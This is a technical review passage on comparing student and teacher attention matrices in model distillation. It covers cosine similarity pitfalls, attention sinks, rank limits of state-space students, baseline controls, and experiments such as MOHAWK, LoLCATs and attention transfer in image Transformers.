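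They then replaced every attention matrix with its average, so that the weights no longer depended on the text. Scores on six tasks fell by only 8% on average, but RoBERTa's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31, while its score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93. The stronger models lost more. These models read text in both directions, so the figures may not carry over to models that generate text. Still, a student could learn only the average patterns and have a high cosine, yet lack the text-dependent attention that harder tasks need.

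Attention matrices can have a high cosine similarity even between models that nobody paired as teacher and student. In *IAM*, Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025) matched each attention matrix in Qwen2-72B with the most similar one in Qwen2-7B and found an average cosine of 0.954. Between Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.2-1B, which come from different developers, the average was 0.568. Picking the best match from many heads raises the first figure, and the models' different tokenizers lower the second. Even so, a best-match score of 0.95 between a student and a teacher from the same family would be unremarkable.

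### Weights without values

The effect of an attention weight depends on the value vector it multiplies. Consider these rows for a three-token text:

- teacher: (0.9, 0.1, 0)
- student: (0.9, 0, 0.1)

Suppose the teacher's attention weights over three tokens are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the student's are (0.9, 0, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.81 / 0.82, or 0.988. Suppose also that both models have the same value vectors, and that the first is zero and the other two are orthogonal. The teacher then outputs a tenth of the second vector and the student a tenth of the third, so their outputs are orthogonal. The cosine is high because the shared weight of 0.9 contributes 0.81 to the dot product, even though it multiplies a zero vector and so adds nothing to either output.

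Real sinks come close to this. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is useful to the head. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head with all its weight on a sink adds nothing to the token only if the sink's value vector is zero, and that trained models learn sink values close to zero. The sink weight still matters because it determines how much weight is left for other tokens, and so how strongly the head acts.

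A state-space student doesn't need a sink, since its rows don't have to add up to 1. With the same values as before, a student row of (0, 0.1, 0) gives exactly the teacher's output, but its cosine with the teacher's row is only 0.11. Sinks can therefore give a poor student a high cosine or a faithful student a low one.

One remedy is to account for the size of the values. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, ‖α f(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output projections. In BERT, the separator token received large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave it more weight tended to give it a shorter f(x). The rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Weighting by length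 should therefore change a similarity score mainly where special tokens and punctuation receive much of the attention.

To apply this to a student, one multiplies each column of the student's attention matrix by the length of that token's value vector, does the same for the teacher, and then computes the cosine. In the first example the score drops from 0.988 to 0, as it should. But the weighted cosine still ignores scale: a student row of (0, 1, 0) would score 1 against the teacher's row even though its output is ten times as large. The report should therefore also include the relative size of the outputs.

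### Different weights, same output

In the second counterexample, the cosine is 0 but the outputs are identical. The teacher's row is (1, 0), the student's is (0, 1), and both tokens have the same value vector. This can happen in practice because many current models add information about position only to queries and keys, so in the first layer two occurrences of the same word have exactly the same value vector. The teacher could attend to the first "Mary" in a text and the student to the second, with no difference in output.

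In general, if N is any matrix for which NV = 0, then

(P + N)V = PV + NV = PV

so adding N to the attention matrix leaves the output unchanged. In the example, N has the row (−1, 1), which subtracts one value vector from an identical one.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) works out how much a row of attention weights can change without changing the head's output. Suppose the row has n weights and each value vector has d_v entries. The output fixes at most d_v combinations of the weights, and the requirement that they add up to 1 fixes one more. That leaves at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change, which is at least 959 for a row of 1,024 weights and 64-entry values. Softmax weights are all strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them non-negative. If n exceeds d_v + 1, infinitely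 many valid attention rows therefore give the same output. With a causal mask, n is the number of tokens up to the current position, so the early rows of a text have less of this freedom or none.

The proof treats the weights as free numbers, whereas a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative matrix only if the head could produce it. V also changes from text to text, so a change to the weights that leaves the output the same on one text will usually alter it on another. In the example, the two heads would give different outputs if the second "Mary" were "Anna".

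An earlier dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions raised the same issue. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. For each text, they kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction. They often found them. For one negative film review, the prediction stayed the same when the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was". In exceptions such as detecting diabetes in hospital records, a few words seem to determine the answer, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

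Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but their models' attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's weights did.

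They also tested whether the weights held useful information by fixing them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from an alternative model. The original weights had evidently captured which words matter, unlike the alternative ones.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a model might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights and that a prediction can have several valid explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative models exist for some datasets and consider this a reason for caution. Their standard is more relevant to distillation because a student is a complete model that has to compute its weights for every text. Even by that standard, matching predictions do not guarantee matching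 attention. A Transformer has many attention layers, so later layers have more opportunity to compensate for differences in earlier ones.

### Other measures

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares two probability distributions by summing p log(p/m) over the tokens, where p is the teacher's weight and m the student's. It is sensitive to tokens that get a small weight from the teacher and a much smaller one from the student. For example, a token with a teacher weight of 0.01 and a student weight of 0.0001 adds 0.046 to the divergence but hardly affects the cosine. KL divergence suits linear-attention students whose weights are positive and add up to 1. It doesn't work for most state-space students, because it is undefined for negative weights and infinite if the student gives zero weight to a token that the teacher uses. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with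 the average of the two, avoids the infinite values and never exceeds 0.693, but it also requires probabilities.

Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean first, is clearly better than cosine for diffuse heads. Two nearly uniform rows with unrelated fluctuations have a cosine of about 0.99 but a correlation near 0. Subtracting one overall mean does not remove sinks or local attention. To remove those, one can subtract each head's average matrix over many texts, the average Hassid and colleagues used, and compare what remains.

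CKA can be badly misleading for attention matrices. In its usual linear form, with positions as the examples, it tests whether the same pairs of positions have similar rows in each matrix, not whether each position attends to the same tokens in both. If one head attends only to the current token and another only to the previous one, their cosine on a 100-token text is 0.01, but their CKA is 0.99.

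Brunner and colleagues address the equal-value problem with effective attention, which removes from each row the part that the value vectors cancel out. In the "Mary" example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (0.5, 0.5). In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are the same for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer, and the middle layers' strong attention to the separator token disappears in effective attention. Effective weights can be negative, but *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights remain probabilities. For a given set of values, effective attention contains the same information as the head's output, expressed as weights on tokens. Comparing effective attention is therefore close to comparing outputs directly, but it also works if student and teacher have value vectors of different sizes.

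Here is how the measures score the two counterexamples:

| Measure | Zero-value sink | Equal values |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.988 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.979 | −1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 = identical, 0.693 = maximum) | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| Cosine weighted by value length | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of effective attention | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine of the outputs | 0 | 1 |

Only the last two give the right answer in both cases. Weighting by value length fails in the second case because it uses the lengths of the value vectors but not their directions.

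The plain cosine can still be useful for choosing between candidates. Zhao and colleagues replaced attention matrices in the second half of Qwen2-72B with the most similar ones from Qwen2-7B and measured the log perplexity, which was 2.136 for the unmodified model. It rose to 2.414 when they chose the replacements by cosine, to 2.427 by the sum of absolute differences, and to 5.376 by Pearson correlation. The Pearson result is surprising because the mean weight in long texts is so small that correlation and cosine should usually pick similar matches. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the gap.

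The cosine was a poorer guide to which layers Zhao and colleagues could safely replace. Apart from the first two layers, the first half of Qwen2-72B had the closest matches in the smaller model, yet replacing layers from the front ruined performance. Replacing layers from the back worked best, even compared with replacing the most similar ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that errors introduced early accumulate through later layers. If so, the damage from replacing a layer can depend on its position, even when the cosine is the same.

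### Controls for a reported value

Since unrelated matrices can score anywhere from near 0 to near 1, a reported cosine needs something to compare it with. The patterns described above suggest five comparisons, each of which isolates a different source of similarity:

| Comparison | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| Teacher and an untrained student | The architecture accounts for the similarity |
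| Teacher and a student trained on the same text without distillation | Ordinary language training accounts for it |
| Student layer and the wrong teacher layer | The similarity is not specific to the layer |
| Teacher on one text and student on another | The similarity does not depend on the content |
| Student and a second teacher trained from another random seed | The similarity is not specific to the teacher |

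Similarity scores can be very high even before the student is trained. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found a CKA of 0.99 between image networks with random weights, because both networks preserved similarities already present in the input images. Adjusting for those similarities lowered the score to 0.43. Attention matrices can also be similar before training, because untrained softmax heads are often nearly uniform and a state-space layer's initial decay can already give more weight to recent tokens. If a conversion method copies weights from the teacher, researchers should also measure the student just after copying, to separate the effects of copying and distillation.

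An undistilled student has the same architecture and training text as the distilled student but is trained without access to the teacher. Any two models that predict English well may attend to some of the same words, so the undistilled student's similarity to the teacher shows how much similarity to expect without distillation. This baseline also accounts for limits on which attention matrices the architecture can form, since both students share those limits.

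Different layers of a single model can have very similar attention, so a student layer may score high even against the wrong teacher layer. In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) averaged the heads in each layer of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between most pairs of layers was only about 0.05. When they instead compared individual heads with the same number in adjacent layers, the divergence rose to about 0.2, no better than pairing heads at random. If a student layer's cosine with the teacher layer it is mapped to is barely higher than with the other teacher layers, the data don't support the layer mapping.

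Layers with such similar attention matrices are not interchangeable. Mu and colleagues found that the similarity fell once they multiplied the attention weights by the values. When they made early layers of LLaMA3-8B reuse the previous layer's attention matrix, performance could collapse. Rajabzadeh, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *EchoAtt*, also found high cosines between the inner layers of several models. When they made 77% of TinyLlama's attention layers share matrices, its average benchmark score fell from 40.2 to 36.5 even after further training, and distillation recovered only about half of the drop.

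**Shuffled inputs.** This control gives the student and the teacher different texts of the same length and computes the cosine as usual. The effects of the mask, sinks and local attention remain, but agreement about particular words disappears. This is probably the most informative of the five controls for the effort involved, since it requires no additional training.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turned shuffling into a general procedure for adjusting similarity scores. They shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, compute the score each time, and use a high percentile of those scores, such as the 95th, as the threshold τ. A score s at or below τ becomes 0, and a higher one becomes (s − τ) / (1 − τ), so a perfect score remains 1. A cosine of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.50, which is stronger evidence that the student's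 attention varies with the content as its teacher's does than a cosine of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.93, which becomes 0.29.

Researchers who searched for the best-matching head or layer have to repeat the search for every shuffle. Otherwise, as Gröger and colleagues show, deeper models can look more similar only because they have more layers to search. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) repeats the search for each of 500 shuffles, applying the shuffle to all layers of a model before selecting the best layers again.

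Stanton and colleagues used a second teacher to check output agreement, and the same check works for attention. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how similar attention is across separately trained models. For most designs, they trained 50 small GPT-type models that differed only in random seed. They compared the models' flattened attention matrices by cosine. Because heads have no fixed order, the researchers matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of the other model.

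In an eight-layer model, the average cosine was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Each layer needs its own baseline, because a student score of 0.95 would be below the baseline in the first layer but well above it in the fifth. The baseline also depends on the text and on how the teacher was trained. Similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Switching to an optimiser that restrains weight growth raised similarity in the deeper models, although perplexity hardly changed.

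Training a second teacher as a control takes a lot of compute for a large model, and few teams will do it. It may not be necessary for smaller models, since Bali and colleagues cite several Pythia models that already exist in versions trained from nine different seeds. A team that distils one of these versions could compare its student with the other eight using little extra compute, provided that it searches for matching heads in the same way for all nine.

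## Direct measurements: how close students come to the teacher's matrices

A state-space student can't match every attention matrix, however long it trains, because its fixed-size state limits the cosine similarity a single head can reach. This limit is low for some useful patterns, such as copying a long list. Knowing the limit therefore helps in judging how close a trained student has come to its teacher.

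### The limit set by the state size

Pick a token k somewhere in the text and consider the weights that the tokens from k onwards give to the tokens before k. In the unrolled recurrence, each of these weights splits into two factors:

M_ij = (C_i A_i ⋯ A_k) (A_(k-1) ⋯ A_(j+1) B_j) for j < k ≤ i

The first factor is a row of N numbers that does not depend on j, and the second is a column of N numbers that does not depend on i. The block of weights is therefore the product of a matrix with N columns and a matrix with N rows, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most N. Any information the later tokens get from the earlier ones must pass through the N numbers in the state.

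In the one-number layer from earlier, with a decay of 0.5 and a text of four tokens, tokens 3 and 4 give the first two tokens the weights (0.25, 0.5) and (0.125, 0.25). The second row is half the first, and when N = 1, one row is always a multiple of the other. A softmax head could instead have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), because taking exponentials can turn a low-rank table of scores into a full-rank matrix.

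The bound applies only to blocks below the diagonal, not to the whole matrix. If every token in a head attends only to itself, the head's matrix has full rank, but a state-space layer can still produce it with N = 1 because no information needs to be carried over from earlier tokens.

Copying is much harder. Suppose a text lists 64 different words and then repeats them in the same order, and each repeated word attends only to its first occurrence. The block of weights from the second half to the first is a 64-by-64 identity matrix, whose rank is 64. For any m-by-m matrix X of rank at most N, the diagonal entries add up to at most √N ‖X‖, and the identity has length √m. The best possible cosine on the block is therefore

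√N ‖X‖ / (‖X‖ √m) = √(N/m)

With a state size of N = 16 and a list of m = 64 words, the ceiling is 0.5. Increasing the state size to 64 removes the limit for this list, but for a list of 256 words the ceiling is again 0.5.

A head can reach a cosine of 0.5 by copying 16 words perfectly and failing to copy the other 48. It can also reach 0.5 with a blurred copy of all 64. For every repeated word, it would put a weight of 0.25 on the right word and small positive and negative weights, typically around 0.05 in size, on the 63 wrong ones. A later layer might be able to pick out the right word from the blurred version, but it can't recover the 48 missing words. The mean row cosine separates the two cases. It is 0.25 for the head that copies 16 words, if we count an empty row as 0, and 0.5 for the blurred one.

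The rest of the matrix can raise the cosine similarity enough to obscure this failure. If each of the first 64 words attends only to itself, the maximum similarity for the full 128-token matrix rises to √(80/128), or 0.79, although the head can still copy no more than 16 words exactly. *MetaLA* (Chou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit in terms of memory. A linear layer with state size d can reproduce arbitrary attention exactly over only d tokens, so it has to keep the most important ones and discard the rest.

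Averaging matrices across heads or channels can completely hide the limit on each one's rank. Suppose four heads each copy a different 16 of the 64 words. Each head's matrix has a cosine of 0.5 on the block, but their average is a quarter of the identity matrix and has a cosine of 1. The channels of a Mamba layer share B and C, but their states decay at different rates, which is enough to give their average a higher rank than any single channel can have. In Vision-Mamba-Tiny, the average over a layer's channels could in principle have full rank for a 197-token image, although N is 16. No channel applies that average to its inputs, so a high cosine for the average does not show that the layer has overcome the limit.

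### Fitting real attention matrices

Real attention may not often need a high rank. In 2024, Bick and colleagues tested this by running the Transformer Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 samples of 512 tokens. They took one random head from each layer and looked for the closest match to its attention matrix in each of several families of matrices. Because they fitted every matrix separately, the test shows which matrices a layer could form, not whether a student would learn to compute them from the text.

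For most families they used 10,000 steps of gradient descent per sample. For the general state-space family, which allows any matrix that satisfies the rank bound, they cut each block below the diagonal down to rank N and left the diagonal as it was. These are the Frobenius distances on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Matrix family | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
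| Low-rank (linear attention) | 0.619 | 0.322 | 0.132 |
| Low-rank with one decay rate per head (RetNet) | 0.530 | 0.268 | 0.110 |
| Mamba-2 without its diagonal term | 0.522 | 0.262 | 0.107 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.477 | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| General state-space | 0.266 | 0.127 | 0.046 |

Three other text collections gave very similar results. Bick and colleagues also fitted Toeplitz matrices, in which a weight depends only on how far apart two tokens are, as in a convolution. These have no state size, and their distance from the teacher's matrices was 12.0.

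State size matters more than the choice among the families in the table. Plain linear attention with N = 32 comes closer to the teacher than Mamba-2 with N = 16, and Mamba-2 with N = 32 comes closer than the general family with N = 16. Mamba-2's advantage over linear attention at N = 16 is 0.142. Having any decay at all accounts for 0.089 of this, and a constant that Mamba-2 can add along the diagonal accounts for 0.045. Letting the decay vary from token to token, which is supposed to make Mamba-2 selective, accounts for only 0.008.

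In theory, decay should make no difference in this test. If p_i is the product of all the decay factors up to token i, the mask entry for tokens i and j equals p_i / p_j. A linear-attention layer can imitate the decay by multiplying the query at i by p_i and dividing the key at j by p_j, and Chou and colleagues write the parallel form of linear models this way. Apart from the diagonal constant, linear attention and Mamba-2 can therefore form the same matrices, as long as no decay factor is exactly zero.

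But with a decay of 0.9 per token, the keys at the end of a 512-token text would have to be about 10²³ times as large as those at the start, and gradient descent is unlikely to find such a solution. It would be even harder for a trained layer, because it has to compute its keys from the tokens and would need to make them grow exponentially with position. The gap between the two families in the table is probably due more to what optimisation can reach than to what the matrices can express, and we should expect a wider gap between trained students.

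Attention sinks probably explain the poor result for Toeplitz matrices. Suppose every token in a 512-token text puts 65% of its attention on the first token. Those weights form a column with a Euclidean length of 14.7. A Toeplitz matrix must give the same weight to all pairs of tokens that are equally far apart, so even the best fit is a distance of 14.6 from this column. A state-space head can represent the column exactly with N = 1, by storing the first token and never overwriting it. Much of the improvement from 12.0 to 0.619 may therefore come from matching the sink, which often contributes little to the output.

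Bick and colleagues do not report cosines, but the Toeplitz result allows a rough estimate. A matrix of zeros is a Toeplitz matrix, so the best Toeplitz fit can't be further from the teacher's matrix than zero is, and the teacher's matrices must have an average length of at least 12. If all the distances are on the same scale, an error of 0.619 is about 5% of that length, which corresponds to a cosine of nearly 0.999. Every family in the table would score at least that well at every state size, so their cosines would be indistinguishable at two decimal places.

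Such close fits would be surprising for heads with sharp, varied attention, so I would not rely on the exact figure. An average over heads is also weak evidence about the few heads that copy or look up earlier tokens, which the rank bound affects most.

### Fit and accuracy

Bick and colleagues report a consistent correlation between these distances and the accuracy of trained students: the closer a family comes to the teacher's matrices, the better its students perform. To test this, they converted Phi-1.5, a Transformer from Microsoft with 1.3 billion parameters, into students with three kinds of mixing matrix. They trained all three with the same recipe, first to match the outputs of the teacher's attention blocks and then to match its predictions. Here are the results next to the fitting distances at N = 16:

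| Mixing matrix | Fitting distance | Distance between block outputs | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz | 12.0 | 9.6 | 35.0 |
| Low-rank | 0.619 | 7.6 | 36.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.477 | 5.5 | 59.2 |

The families with smaller distances are also more accurate, but three families would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Larger reductions in distance do not bring larger gains in accuracy. Going from Toeplitz to low-rank matrices reduces the distance by 11.4 and adds 1.4 points of accuracy, while going from low-rank to Mamba-2 reduces it by only 0.142 and adds 22.8 points. The correlation coefficient between distance and accuracy is about −0.55, and with three data points even a much stronger correlation would mean little. The distances also come from a different teacher, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the table does not show how close these students came to Phi-1.5's matrices.

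The five tasks are multiple-choice tests, two with two options and three with (almost always) four, so guessing gives an average accuracy of about 35%. The Toeplitz and low-rank students scored close to that. If neither learned the tasks, the 1.4-point difference between them can't show whether a better fit helps, and the accuracies only distinguish the one student that learned the tasks from the two that didn't.

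A student with low-rank matrices can still do better than guessing. In *LoLCATs*, Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024) converted the larger Llama 3 8B into a student with plain linear attention and a learned feature map. It averaged 62.0% on the same five tasks, against 73.1% for its teacher. The low-rank Phi student probably failed more because of how it computed its queries and keys, or how it was trained, than because of the rank of its matrices.

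Bick and colleagues also tracked matrix distance during training, which is more informative because it follows the same student over time. After training the student's matrices to match the teacher's, they trained its blocks to match the teacher's outputs. During this later training, the matrices first moved away from the teacher's and then came closer again, while the outputs improved. A student can evidently become a better copy of its teacher's layers while its matrices become less similar. One likely reason is that the convolution and the gate start to change at this stage, so the matrix no longer accounts for everything the layer does. Because the matrices later came closer again, matching outputs seems to make them more similar to the teacher's, at least in part.

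*CompoDistill* (2025) provides larger-scale evidence that similarity and performance are linked when the student is also a Transformer. It studies models that answer questions about images. It groups 5,000 questions by how similar the student's attention to the image was to the teacher's, and finds that the student gave the correct answer a higher probability when the similarity was higher. The paper calls this direct evidence that aligning attention drives better performance, but easy questions could produce the same pattern. If a picture shows one large dog and the question is about the dog, both models will probably attend to the dog and the student will probably answer correctly, whether or not it learned where to attend from the teacher. Comparing questions on which the teacher was equally confident would remove some of this effect.

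### Vision Mamba, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues measured cosine similarity at each layer between a pretrained image Transformer and two state-space students, both versions of Vision Mamba. One student was trained conventionally on labelled images, and the other was trained with their alignment method. In the aligned student, similarity falls slightly before layer 3 and then rises sharply.

Wang and colleagues attribute the early dip to the local focus of early layers. They take the later rise as a sign that alignment teaches the student to imitate the Transformer's attention and restores long-range connections that ordinary training tends to lose. Encouragingly, the method never compares full attention matrices during training, so the student was not trained to maximise this similarity directly. But the method does align B and C, which largely determine the student's matrix, so the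 similarity is still close to what the student was trained to maximise.

The paper's explanation of the dip is less convincing. To support the claim that early layers are local, it cites a study of convolutional networks rather than a measurement of these models. And local attention ought to suit a state-space layer, whose decay favours recent tokens. It might not suit Vision Mamba, though, because the model reads an image row by row. On the usual grid of 14 by 14 patches, the patch directly above the current one is 14 steps back, so a head that attends to nearby patches in the image has to reach fairly far back in the sequence.

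The rise in later layers could also come from how the student is initialized. Wang and colleagues start the aligned student with almost no decay, so that earlier patches do not fade, and this alone makes its matrices more diffuse than those of an ordinary Vision Mamba. If the Transformer's attention also spreads out with depth, the cosine would rise even if the two models attended to different patches, because diffuse matrices have high cosine similarity by default. Measuring an untrained student with the same initial decay would show how much of the curve comes from this choice.

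The ordinarily trained student is a useful baseline, but comparing it with the aligned student doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the aligned student also learned from the teacher's predictions. A third student, trained on those predictions without alignment, would separate the two effects.

Besides the pooling of heads, channels and directions, the paper leaves out other details that one would need to interpret the curve:

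- Wang and colleagues do not confirm that the plot pairs the student's 24 layers with the Transformer's 12 in the same way as in training, so "layer 3" could be a quarter of the way through the network or an eighth.
- They do not give the number of images.
- They do not compare the student with an unrelated Transformer or with the teacher's attention on a different image.

A single value per layer can also hide large differences between heads, even when both models are Transformers. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's comparison of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, the cosines for individual pairs of heads ranged from 0.61 to 0.99. A student could match most of its teacher's heads, miss a few important ones, and still have a smooth, rising curve.

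### Recovered weights in converted language models

Matching outputs can be enough to recover the teacher's attention weights, as it was for the students that Zhang and colleagues converted from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In each layer, their best design applies ordinary softmax attention to the most recent 64 tokens and linear attention to all earlier ones. In the first stage of training, the student learns to reproduce the output of each attention layer but is not trained directly to match the attention weights.

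Zhang and colleagues then plotted the attention weights on held-out texts of 1,024 tokens. The student's weights often looked like the teacher's, about as much as those of a student trained to match the weights directly. They did not look alike before training, so the architecture alone can't explain the resemblance. Students that used only linear attention resembled the teacher less.

The softmax window could have produced this resemblance by itself, so Zhang and colleagues also plotted how the last 32 tokens attend to the first 32, far outside the window. The weights often matched there too. But sinks usually form on the very first token, so a student that had learned only to put a lot of weight there would look fairly good in these plots. Comparing weights on tokens in the middle of the text would be a harder test.

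Many different attention rows can give the same output, but the first stage of training limits which of them this student can produce, which makes the recovery less surprising. In that stage, Zhang and colleagues freeze the teacher's query, key and value projections and train only the feature maps and a factor that balances the window against the linear part. The student therefore starts with the teacher's queries and keys, and for each head it must find one feature map for the queries and one for the keys that work on all texts. A student that learned its queries and keys from scratch might match the outputs with quite different attention weights.

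Zhang and colleagues also judge the match only by eye, from plots of four heads in each of five layers for both models, or 40 of 2,048 heads in total. Such plots cannot show how much the finished model relies on its linear part, which is a question for ablation experiments.

For some linear-attention students, matching the teacher's attention weights directly works worse than matching its outputs. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two objectives in image models, tuning the strength of each separately. Both led to similar accuracy in students whose weights are positive and add up to 1, but matching the weights was consistently worse in InLine, a design whose weights can be negative.

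Qin and colleagues attribute this to the negative weights. The formula for InLine suggests an additional reason. For n tokens, with k̄ as the mean key and s as a scaling constant, the weight is

M_ij = (1 + s q_i · (k_j − k̄)) / n

InLine's attention weights in each row add up to 1, but they grow only linearly with the score. To put all the weight on one of 197 tokens, that token's scaled score must exceed the average by 196. With softmax, a score 10 higher than every other token's is enough for a weight of 99%. Such a student can easily represent diffuse attention but needs extreme queries and keys to represent sharp attention, so training it to copy a sharp attention matrix may be a poor use of training.

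### Errors in later layers

Sharp attention was a problem for the language models as well. In Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues found larger output errors where the teacher's attention was more concentrated, and adding the softmax window reduced them. Errors were also much larger in later layers. When they trained all layers together, the mean squared error there could be 200 times that in earlier layers.

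For larger models they divided the network into blocks of consecutive layers and trained each block separately. The differences remained enormous:

| Teacher | Layers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First 5 | 0.0008 |
| | Middle (40–44) | 0.25 |
| | Last 5 | 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | First 9 | 0.03 |
| | Middle (63–71) | 2.75 |
| | Final block | 48.66 |

The increase is uneven. In the 405B model, the error falls from 3.62 in layers 72–80 to 0.29 in layers 90–98 before rising again. Accumulated error can't explain the pattern, because during this stage every layer receives the teacher's activations rather than the student's. Some of the increase may come from larger value vectors in later layers. If the outputs are ten times as large, the same relative error gives a squared error 100 times as large. Dividing each error by the squared size of the teacher's output would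 show how much of the increase comes from larger relative error.

This trend seems to contradict the Vision Mamba curve, where later layers were more similar to the teacher, but the two studies used different models and measured different things. Both results could hold even within one model, because cosine similarity ignores the value vectors and the overall scale of the attention matrices. A late layer's attention matrices could therefore have a high cosine similarity to the teacher's while the layer's output was badly wrong.

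Small errors in each layer can also add up to a large error in the whole model. Zhang and colleagues tested plain linear attention with two teachers and two feature maps. After the layers had learned to match the teacher's outputs, the four complete students had perplexities between 19 and 79 on held-out instructions and answers. Briefly fine-tuning only the attention projections lowered all four perplexities to between 3.0 and 4.1. Similarity measured layer by layer on the teacher's activations would not have shown most of that difference. It is worth measuring again after fine-tuning, which changes the projections that produce the queries and keys.

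## Training experiments: does matching attention make a better student?

Training a student to match its teacher's attention usually helps a little, mainly early in training or when data are scarce. Matching for too long can make the student worse. The best evidence comes from experiments that compare the accuracy of students trained with and without matching.

### The three stages of MOHAWK

MOHAWK, the conversion method of Bick and colleagues, has three training stages with separate losses. In the first stage, each student layer learns to produce the teacher's mixing matrix. If u is the input to a layer, P(u) the teacher's attention matrix for that input and M(u) the student's, the loss is the Frobenius distance

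L₁ = ‖P(u) − M(u)‖

In the second stage, each student layer learns to produce the same output as the attention layer it replaces:

L₂ = ‖teacher layer(u) − student layer(u)‖

The layers train independently in both stages. Bick and colleagues then copy the teacher's other weights into the student, including the token embeddings and the feed-forward networks. In the third stage, the complete student learns to match the teacher's predictions:

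L₃ = −Σ_w p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to w as the next token. This is ordinary distillation. For their final student, Bick and colleagues spent 80 million tokens on the first stage, 160 million on the second and 2.76 billion on the third, so matrix matching took less than 3% of the training.

To find out what each stage contributes, they trained students with different combinations of stages, always using 5 billion tokens in total. The teacher was Phi-1.5, which averages 64.9% on the six test tasks. These are the students' averages (%):

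| Stages | Phi-Mamba, no attention layers | Hybrid, 4 of 24 attention layers kept | Phi-1.5, attention relearned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| 3 only | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

Adding the matrix stage raised the average for all three students, even though it left fewer tokens for the other stages. The student with the teacher's own architecture reached the teacher's average only with all three stages. Early matrix matching also brought the layers' outputs closer to the teacher's at the end of the second stage.

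The gains from matching matrices are small, though. Matching layer outputs added 7.8 points for Phi-Mamba, and matching matrices added another 0.4. No run used only the first and third stages, so matrix matching might help a student more if it skips output matching.

The gains are also uneven. With the matrix stage, Phi-Mamba did better on three tasks and worse on the other three. Its average rose only because of a 2.5-point gain on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The Phi-1.5 student's average also rose only because of WinoGrande, where it gained 4.4 points, while its average across the other five tasks fell. Moudgil and colleagues, who used the same six tasks among others, report a standard error of 1.4 points for WinoGrande and between 0.5 and 1.3 for the rest. With errors of that size, a six-task average would have a standard error of about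 0.4 points, so a gain of 0.4 could easily be chance. The hybrid's gain of 0.8 is a little more convincing.

During the second stage, the student's matrices first move away from the teacher's while its outputs improve. Together with the ablation, this suggests that the teacher's matrices are a useful starting point, but that the student does not need to stay close to them.

### Attention transfer between image Transformers

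Matching has produced much larger gains in students that are also Transformers. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from pretraining. Their teacher was a 24-layer image Transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The student had the same architecture but started with random weights, and learned to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

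They transferred attention in two ways. In Attention Copy, the teacher processes each image alongside the student, and the student uses the teacher's attention matrices instead of computing its own. In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own matrices and has an additional loss for each head,

L = −Σ_ij P_ij log M_ij

which is smallest when its weights equal the teacher's. The student has to learn everything else from the labels.

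| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 83.0 |
| Attention Copy | 85.1 |
| Attention Distillation | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7 |
| Attention Copy from an untrained teacher | 72.7 |

The teacher's attention alone thus helped as much as all its weights. Attention from an untrained network (last row) seriously hurt performance, so the benefit came from what the teacher had learned and not from fixing the attention in advance. Copying attention in only the last 15 layers gave almost the full benefit, which suggests that attention matters most in later layers. In the language models converted with LoLCATs, the later layers also had the largest output errors.

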